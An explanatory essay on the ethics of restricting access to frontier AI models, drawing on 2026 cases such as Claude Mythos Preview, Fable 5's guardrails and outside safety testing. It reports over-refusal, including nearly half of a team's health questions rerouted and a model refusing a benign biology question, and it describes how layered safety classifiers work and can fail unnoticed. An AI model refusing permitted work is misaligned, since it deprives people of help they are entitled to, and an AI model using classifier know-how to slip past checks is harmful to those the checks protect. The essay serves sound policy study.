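# Restricting access to frontier AI models: the ethical arguments and what they mean for researchers

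## What it means to restrict access to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it, called the provider, decides who may use it, for what, and for how long. Providers sometimes withhold their strongest models from the public, block whole subjects in the versions they release, or withdraw a model from people who already had access. People disagree about whether providers should do this, and the question is particularly important to researchers because their work often depends on the models or subjects being restricted.

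In June 2026, a team of physicians and researchers in Boston encountered two of these restrictions in a single week. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 common health questions into Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just opened to the public. For 243 of them (48.6%), the system displayed a notice before any answer and passed the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another 21 answers began and then broke off. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to the weaker model, while Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure. The team did not record Opus 4.8's replies, so the study doesn't show how much worse off a patient would have been. The team tested only part of a 3,173-question benchmark because they were entering each question by hand and Anthropic suspended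 Fable 5 after four days of public access.

### Ways of using a model

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break a decision about access to a model into three choices: which parts of the model to share, what people may do with those parts, and which people may do it. The labels "open" and "closed", which people often use, leave out most of this detail. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, draw the second and third choices as a grid, with governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public down one side and kinds of access along the other. The same model can be in several cells at once, because different groups can have different kinds of access to it.

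Most people have hosted access, which means the model runs on the provider's computers and the user sends it requests. A researcher using an app can try questions by hand and see what ordinary users see. A programming interface, or API, lets the researcher's own software send the requests, which makes it practical to ask the same question hundreds of times or process a large archive of texts. Some providers also let customers use the API to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In every case, the provider can change the model or cut the user off.

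With open weights, the provider publishes the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it, study its internals and keep an unchanged copy for later work. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, and Kembery and colleagues write that a poor decision to publish creates risks everywhere and indefinitely.

A few outsiders get more than the public does while the weights stay with the provider. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this inside access by depth:

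- **Black-box access** lets a tester send requests and read answers. It can include a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, or a version with its filters switched off.
- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With those probabilities a tester can estimate how likely a rare answer is without asking thousands of times. Fine-tuning on the tester's own data belongs here too, and can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.
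- **White-box access** opens the model's internal activity in full and lets the tester change it. Testers can then look for behaviour that never shows up in questions and answers.

A provider can remove a model's guardrails (the technical limits on what the model will do) for a tester without opening up its internals. Deeper access also carries risks for the provider. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can see the internals could reconstruct parts of the design, and that leaked notes on how to defeat a guardrail would help attackers.

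In October 2026, SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risk, had access to several versions of an OpenAI model before its launch. One version had its biology filters turned off, and another, which was never released, had no biology guardrails (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

### Forms of restriction

That unreleased version is one example of a restriction. The other examples come from Anthropic's conduct in 2026, which the company describes in its launch announcement for Fable 5 and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

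| Form | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Keeps a model, or a version of it, from everyone except staff and perhaps testers | GPT-6.2 Astra without biology guardrails |
| Release to chosen partners first | Gives the model to a selected group before, or instead of, the public | Claude Mythos Preview, which went to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in April 2026 |
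| Release with guardrails | Opens the model to all but blocks some subjects | Claude Fable 5, at its launch on 9 June 2026 |
| Limits in the terms of use | Attaches conditions that users must accept | The rule that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days |
| Withdrawal | Removes the model from people who had it | The suspension of Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026 |

These forms overlap. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some guardrails lifted. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so the restriction applied to one configuration of the model.

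A restriction can also come from outside the provider. The June suspension followed a US government order that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

Terms of use create no technical barrier to using a model, but they can deter careful people. Some organisations that test models withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

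### How guardrails work

Providers build guardrails in layers. They use safety training to make the model itself decline dangerous requests, and they add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and stop the ones they score as risky. One layer can fail unnoticed because the other still blocks dangerous requests. SecureBio found such a failure when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off. Its testers asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, and the model refused 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier models at the same stage had refused every time. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Versions with all their guardrails on had refused throughout, so a member of the public could not have seen the fault.

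To make a classifier, developers first write rules for what it should stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls these rules a constitution. Developers use them to produce training examples, train the classifier on those examples, and check that it catches harmful material while letting ordinary questions through.

Checking every request carefully would take a lot of computation, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. The first uses the main model's internal activity, takes very little computation, and covers all traffic. It sends suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate second check, and only the second can refuse them. The first check can therefore flag many harmless exchanges with little effect on users. Both checks assess the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless by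 itself may be harmful as a reply to that request. They keep checking while the model is writing, which is why some answers stop halfway.

Depending on the provider, a blocked request either gets refused or goes to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the company's current procedure. The classifiers check every request along with everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual. The app then reruns biology and chemistry requests on Claude Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques on Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The weaker model has its own classifiers, which may also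 block the request. Over the API, a blocked request ends with a code that gives the reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback beforehand.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. They can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Better training can improve this trade-off. When Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier in August 2026, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests.

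The number of people a classifier affects depends heavily on how many topics it covers. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all of biology, and nearly half of the Boston team's health questions triggered it. The two figures come from very different sets of questions, so they do not show which classifier is more accurate. Even when a classifier flags very little traffic, most of what it flags can be harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and that a classifier which stops 0.05% of traffic always catches it. The classifier will stop 50 requests in every 100,000, and 49 of those will be harmless.

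A fair test has to count both the dangerous requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, since a model that refused everything would never answer a dangerous request. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how many hazardous prompts each model refuses and, separately, how many harmless ones it answers.

### Four kinds of researcher

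Researchers need different kinds of access, so a rule that suits one researcher may ruin another's work.

People who test models for danger need access to them before public release, without guardrails, and for long enough to do the work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week. Guardrails on the public version aren't much of a problem for these testers if the provider gives them another version. But the provider may refuse, because outside access "remains dependent on developer discretion" (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

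Researchers who study how AI works want access to model internals, and to old models as well as new ones. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers gain from studying older models after newer ones appear, and that providers often make the older ones unavailable. Many of these researchers also build AI systems or use a strong model to help with their experiments. They worry about what *Model access for third-parties* calls a model access gap, in which a provider's staff work with much better models than outside safety researchers do. Guardrails can widen the gap directly, since Fable 5's classifiers also cover a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development.

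Biologists and security specialists use models as tools, but their work is often dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can also serve an attack. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step in finding microbes by their DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four open-weight models, two of which scored higher than Opus 5 at their best settings. This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers, but it shows what can happen when a scientist's ordinary subject falls inside a blocked area. Such a scientist needs the guardrail to let the question through, and early access or a view of the model's internals would not help.

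Social scientists use models as research instruments, for instance to sort thousands of documents by topic, or study how models affect the people who use them. Discussions of access can easily overlook them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, which leaves no obvious place for someone who studies elections or loneliness. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) does name social scientists and ethicists among those who should be able to study industry's models. Social scientists most need a model that behaves consistently. If a classifier sends some of a project's documents to a weaker model, two different models have produced the data, and the split may not be random, because documents on sensitive subjects are the most likely to be rerouted. Guardrails also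 change over time. In early November 2026, SecureBio's tracking showed the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rising from about 37% to about 57%. A biologist would welcome that change, but it could spoil a study that was half finished.

### Three views

Those who favour restriction argue first that the possible harm is large. A strong model may give a malicious person uplift, meaning help beyond what other sources could provide. Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and that this justifies frustrating many legitimate users for a time. Another argument for restriction is that a provider can release withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has openly released.

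Opponents reply that a powerful model still exists after access is restricted, and the restriction only determines who can use it. Fortune (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, on Fable 5's limits for AI developers. Howard wanted the company with the leading model to agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while "everyone else should have access to it." On this view, a restriction that exempts the provider's own staff concentrates power in the company that already has the most.

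A middle position is to restrict the model but make exceptions for some researchers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) suggested that providers keep the model on their own computers and give approved researchers deeper access, on condition that they do not share what would let others copy it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, proposed "minimal sufficient access", meaning only as much as the research requires. BioTIER similarly divides biology into a narrow set of restricted topics, riskier research topics open to verified researchers, and the rest, which is open to everyone. Companies call such arrangements trusted access, though vetted access is a plainer term. Supporters have to say who does the vetting, and it is awkward for a provider to vet its own critics.

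## The case for restricting access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Its published reasons include most of the general arguments for restricting access.

### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February. In testing, they saw that it could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a machine or take it over. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, on flaws in the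 part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's usual protections, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, so these exploits would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. But using the model took little skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning.

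Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for withholding it. They worried most that it could combine several partial break-ins into a complete attack.

Anthropic instead gave the model to defenders, through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), partners could use it only for cybersecurity. Safety classifiers monitored for misuse, such as building computer worms, but did not block anything, because defenders' work can look very much like an attack.

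The company also said it would keep Mythos Preview from the public, but aimed to give all its users models of the same class once it had guardrails that could stop the most dangerous answers. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of that class with guardrails, to everyone. Access still has two tiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

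### Four arguments and their premises

Four arguments support decisions like this one. Each combines a moral premise with factual ones, and evidence can settle only the factual ones.

| Argument | Moral premise | Empirical premises |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party harm | Nobody should expose outsiders to a grave risk they have not accepted so that others can gain something smaller. | Open access makes grave misuse more likely, and blocked users lose comparatively little. |
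| Irreversibility | A person who is unsure should prefer the mistake that can be corrected. | Some harms and some releases are permanent, and a provider learns something useful by waiting. |
| Defenders' time | People who protect others should get a dangerous tool before people who might attack them. | The model exposes flaws faster than defenders can fix them, rivals will not offer the same ability at once, and defenders will use the delay. |
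| Provider responsibility | Someone who knowingly enables serious harm, and could have avoided doing so, shares the blame for it. | The provider has good evidence of the danger, and its product would make a real difference to an attacker. |

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Misuse of a model can harm people who never accepted its terms or got anything in return, such as patients whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people, though Anthropic does not explain how it reached that figure. By contrast, a blocked Fable 5 user usually loses only some quality in the answer. Anthropic argues that this frustration, even if common, weighs less than serious harm to strangers.

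The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published them and hosted models had good guardrails. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. The essay puts the deaths from COVID at about 30 million, and its guess is that open weights would add somewhat more than 0.1% to the yearly chance of a similar pandemic. An extra 0.1% comes to 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher figure must depend on worse odds or deadlier pandemics. The essay describes its estimate as quite uncertain.

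The essay nevertheless argues that publishing these weights would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the companies could use them to make later, more powerful systems safer, and the public would become more aware of the risks. But it calls publication a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. Better estimates could refute the objection that release kills more people than it saves. They could not refute the objection that a company has no right to take such a gamble with other people's lives, which applies even if the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

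### Mistakes that a provider cannot correct

Suppose a provider is unsure whether a model is dangerous and expects to find out by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous, *H* the harm if the provider releases a dangerous model, and *c* the benefit lost by delaying a safe one. Waiting is better whenever *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. If the chance of danger is only 1%, waiting is still better if the harm would be more than 99 times the benefit lost. Supporters of restriction think the harm from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would easily exceed that threshold.

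The calculation assumes that waiting will reveal the answer, or at least produce better guardrails. If it does neither, the same reasoning would justify another delay when the first one ends, and so on indefinitely. Delay can also do permanent damage, as when a patient dies before a new treatment arrives.

The argument is strongest against open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. With hosted access, a provider can start with a small group, widen access as it learns, and cut people off if something goes wrong, but it cannot take back an exploit that a user has already written. A competitor can also copy some of the model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier against distillation partly because someone could release the resulting copy without guardrails.

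### Time for defenders

When a software company learns of a flaw, it writes a fix, called a patch, but attackers can use the flaw until customers install the patch. The patch can even help attackers, since it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public information about Linux flaws that developers had already fixed, and the model wrote exploits for them without further help. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Such work had usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported further Anthropic research in which writing exploits for newly disclosed flaws took hours.

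Carlini and colleagues expect attackers' advantage to be temporary. They compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see whether it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The team expects the same of language models, because developers will be able to find flaws before they ship their code. The danger is in the meantime, while old software is still full of flaws and anyone can search it. The argument therefore supports delaying a model's release but not withholding the model permanently. The delay also has a limit, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

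Repairs have been slow. In April, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found. By 22 May, they had issued 75 patches for the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to its progress report of that date, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted fixes for only 0.8% of all the model's findings. These figures support the claim that defenders need time, but they also make it less likely that a few months will be enough.

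### The biology case

In biology, the case for restriction relies more on the size and permanence of the harm than on giving defenders a head start, because nobody can protect people against a new virus in two weeks. Anthropic's main public example when it launched Fable 5 was a test with adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which cause no disease. Harvard's Wyss Institute describes their protein shell as a go-to vehicle for carrying healthy genes into a patient's tissues.

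Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers these shells, supplied unpublished designs and laboratory results, so the models could not have learned the answers from the scientific literature. Each model had to predict how a genetic change would affect how the shell assembles. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for the task, but they used only their general biological reasoning to beat protein language models, which are AI systems built specifically to work with proteins.

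The skill is dual use. A gene therapist may want to alter the shell so that it reaches a particular tissue, but the shell must still form. Someone trying to make a harmful virus more dangerous also needs changes that leave the virus able to assemble. A model that predicts which changes will work can save either of them failed experiments, and the prediction doesn't reveal who requested it.

Doing well on the test is still far from being able to make a weapon. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait of the virus to predict in this setting. A dangerous virus would need several other traits, and someone would have to make it in a laboratory.

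Anthropic saw another exercise as a more serious warning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, who had 16 hours with the model to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was very small, and no pair worked without the model, so the time saved is a guess by experts.

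From these and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the world's leading specialists in developing a new biological weapon, partly because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But the company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts. It therefore blocked most biology in the public version. If the graders in the crop exercise were roughly right, a biologist who loses access to the model may lose months of work.

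### What a provider knows

The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that Anthropic, once it had these results, knew what its models might enable. A provider cannot tell which of its millions of users will attack someone, but it can foresee that some will try, and it controls what the model will do for them. The attacker's guilt does not excuse a supplier who saw the danger and sold the tool anyway. Anthropic reasoned this way in May, when it wrote that it had not yet released such a model because "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

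If another company is about to release an equally capable model, withholding one may prevent very little harm, so someone who judges actions purely by their results would see little point in it. Others hold that people are responsible first for what they do themselves. On this view, what competitors do matters much less, and a provider should not help an attacker even if a rival would. This is a moral disagreement that no study of attacks could settle.

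A provider's responsibility for a known danger also covers its own use of a model. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review. Staff then had access for six weeks before the model was announced. Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to withhold the model from the public. The company's leaders used their own judgement in deciding to do so, and other people had to decide whether to believe the reasons they gave.

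### The charge that danger is marketing

Many people did not believe developers who said their models were too dangerous to release widely, and some pointed to GPT-2, a model that wrote passable text and was harmless by later standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November.

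The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes the same routine in 2026 as "Scare, hype, release." He notes that several of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme a "fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

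Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the two cases differ because OpenAI did not know in 2019 what its model would do and held it back as a general precaution, while Anthropic named a specific ability, which outsiders can test. Britain's AI Security Institute did so in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

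Reviewers, nearly all of them from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. After testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is evidence against Schneier's claim that Mythos is no better at finding flaws, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

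Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For some of the flaws it could not yet describe, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and a different document would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that until then nobody can tell from the hash what the document contains, or whether it is empty. The method also doesn't verify totals such as "thousands" of flaws.

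Some of the disagreement is about how large and how imminent the danger was. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argues that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, but he accepts that the demonstration proves governments and developers need to prepare. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

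The timing of the public release gives the critics some support. On 2 June Anthropic said it had yet to develop guardrails good enough for a general release, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. Anthropic says it chose to launch quickly with broad guardrails and narrow them afterwards. That is consistent with its April promise, but it is also what Marcus would have predicted. A warning can be good publicity and still be true, so the company's motives matter less than whether outsiders can check its claims.

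### The charge that scarcity pays

A related objection is that a provider can charge more for a model that few people can get. After partners had used up their free credits, Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, cost $10 and $50 respectively.

However, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also turned away every customer outside the programme, although selling to all of them would probably have earned more than selling to about 50 organisations at a higher price. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Credits cost a provider less than their face value and introduce large customers to a product. Anthropic also gave up less revenue if it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.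 Its capacity was limited at least by June, when it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it once capacity allowed.

Self-interest is harder to rule out for Fable 5's guardrail on frontier AI development. Anthropic says it worries that its model could speed up other developers who lack adequate protections, but admits it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models. The guardrail protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals whether or not the worry is justified, and unlike Project Glasswing, it gives nobody outside the company a head start on repairs.

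## The case against restricting access

Fable 5's guardrail on frontier AI development angered many people who accepted its limits on hacking and biology. Anthropic described the guardrail in the system card it published with the model in June 2026, but at first did not tell users when the guardrail weakened their answers. The company added a notice after protests, but critics also object to the restriction itself. Some predict bad consequences, such as a few companies pulling too far ahead of everyone else, and evidence could disprove these predictions. Others argue that a provider wrongs people by refusing them access, or a say in the decision, even if no harm follows.

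Critics also want different things. Asking Anthropic to sell Mythos 5 to every customer is a request for wider hosted access, while other critics want the weights, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

### Concentration of power

Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai set out the argument from power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three years before Fable 5. He was opposing plans to license the developers of the most powerful models, but most of his reasoning also applies to a company that chooses to restrict its own model. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a provider that has to guarantee safety can offer the public only a narrow service. The provider keeps the full model for itself, and its staff can fine-tune that model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, which increases their lead. Outsiders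 who want to compete must steal a model or spend about $100 million, by Howard's estimate, to build their own. Large companies, governments and criminals end up with full access, and everyone else gets only the narrow service.

In 2023 the growing lead was a prediction. By June 2026, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new models, while the guardrail kept customers from doing the same. In November, danielms (2026) judged in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the companies' internal models were far ahead of open-weight models at AI research and that the gap was probably widening. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, so had no obvious reason to understate their abilities.

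Howard's premise that society had time to learn before it regulated also looks weaker now. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development (summarised in Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). If they are right to worry, the leading developers may pull ahead faster than Howard feared, but society also has less time to recover from a mistaken release.

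In June 2026, Howard proposed that the leading company stop using its best model for frontier AI work while everyone else gets access to it. This was partly a test of sincerity. In the thread, which Willison (2026) reposted, Howard explained that he doesn't want AI progress to slow down at all, but that a company that does should start with itself. He also claimed that under his rule the frontier would stop advancing "by definition". That doesn't follow, because a rival close behind could use the leader's model to build a better one. But the rule would stop the leading company from using its best model to extend its lead, which Howard also wanted.

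Andrew Ng, formerly of the research team Google Brain, makes a narrower complaint in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He accepts that limits on hacking and bioweapons seem justified, but objects to the guardrail on AI development, which he compares to Google forbidding people to use its search engine for work on rival search engines. He adds that Anthropic has itself benefited from open research, since Google Brain freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic could answer that a search engine only finds what others have written, whereas Fable 5 can do part of a rival's engineering. But that answer depends on how large the danger is, and Anthropic itself is unsure of that.

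The best reply to these arguments is that access matters less than computing capacity. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports an argument in August between Amodei and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running strong models takes so much computing. He said that open models only partly help, since people need computers to train and run those too. Access alone therefore wouldn't make outsiders equal, but withholding it may still do harm, because a company with both the computers and the best model has two advantages, and restricting access protects its advantage in models.

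Spreading power can also go badly. *The concentration of power in AI labs*, by Belshaw, reports Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate participants and step in when something goes wrong. Howard's remedy has no such framework. He trusts that most people mean well, and that security and disease experts with access to the full models would find and counter threats. That trust is reasonable where defence is quick and inexpensive, but misplaced where a single attacker can do damage that thousands of defenders cannot repair.

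### Arguments for open weights only

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He wants them to be able to inspect a model, adapt it and keep their data away from its developer. Selling access to Mythos 5 to everyone would not satisfy him, because customers would still be renting it. He notes that developers had already shared more than 140,000 altered versions of Meta's open Llama models, which suggests that many people want to adapt the models they use.

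Brooks would allow a restriction only as a last resort, when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. In August 2025, he judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Mythos Preview was writing working exploits overnight for people with no security training. His standard may still be right, but the evidence on hacking now meets more of it than he expected. The evidence on biology is harder to assess, and Anthropic calls its own judgement there unclear. A supporter of restriction would also object that confident evidence of a pandemic risk may come only once a pandemic has happened. Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw.

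A team that included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made an older academic case in the journal *Science* in October 2024. According to Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security*, they examined marginal risk, which is the additional harm people could do with an open model compared with a closed model or a search engine. For many threats, they found only limited evidence of marginal risk. A better-written scam email, for example, still has to get past the protections in browsers, email services and operating systems. They thought restriction would slow innovation, increase secrecy and concentrate power, but accepted that closed models are the best solution in some areas.

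The finding is out of date because it comes from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the question is still the right one to ask about any release. The comparison was also between open models and closed models that the public could already use, so it does not show that Anthropic should have put Mythos Preview on general sale.

Open weights gained powerful supporters in 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had signatures from more than 270 companies and organisations by early August. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. Some signatories also stand to gain from open weights. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that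 the chipmaker Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. OpenAI also signed, although it had given only selected users access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model.

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and said the company had never sought to ban them. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and to base the release decision on the results. This would meet Brooks's demand for evidence, and Brooks would accept outside testing before release. The two therefore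 disagree less about procedure than about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

Publishing weights would not by itself shift much power. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the open letter would embed the companies' products more deeply in daily life, while *Pacing the Frontier* would make the same small group indispensable for writing the safety rules. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that people without computers cannot run a free model, so governments would also have to pay for computing, data and hosting.

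### Science outside the companies

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at a nonprofit, objects to restricting access because of its effect on science. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he argues that an idea becomes part of science when many independent people have tested it and come to accept it, so "you cannot have science advance only within a monolith." He therefore rejects the common belief that the leading companies will make all the major discoveries because they have the best models and the most computing power.

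One argument against restricting access is that it makes results harder to check. If Anthropic's staff publish a result that they reached with a model nobody else may use for such work, outsiders cannot try the method. The same problem could arise in social science. For example, if a provider's researchers report that its newest model changes users' political opinions very little, and an outside team with an older model finds a large effect, nobody could tell whether one team made a mistake or the two models differ.

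In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) extends the argument to safety. He writes that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He argues that if AI could endanger all of humanity, more of the best researchers should be working on the danger, and they shouldn't have to join a private company to do so. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, which makes his objection harder to dismiss than one from someone who thinks talk of the danger is just marketing.

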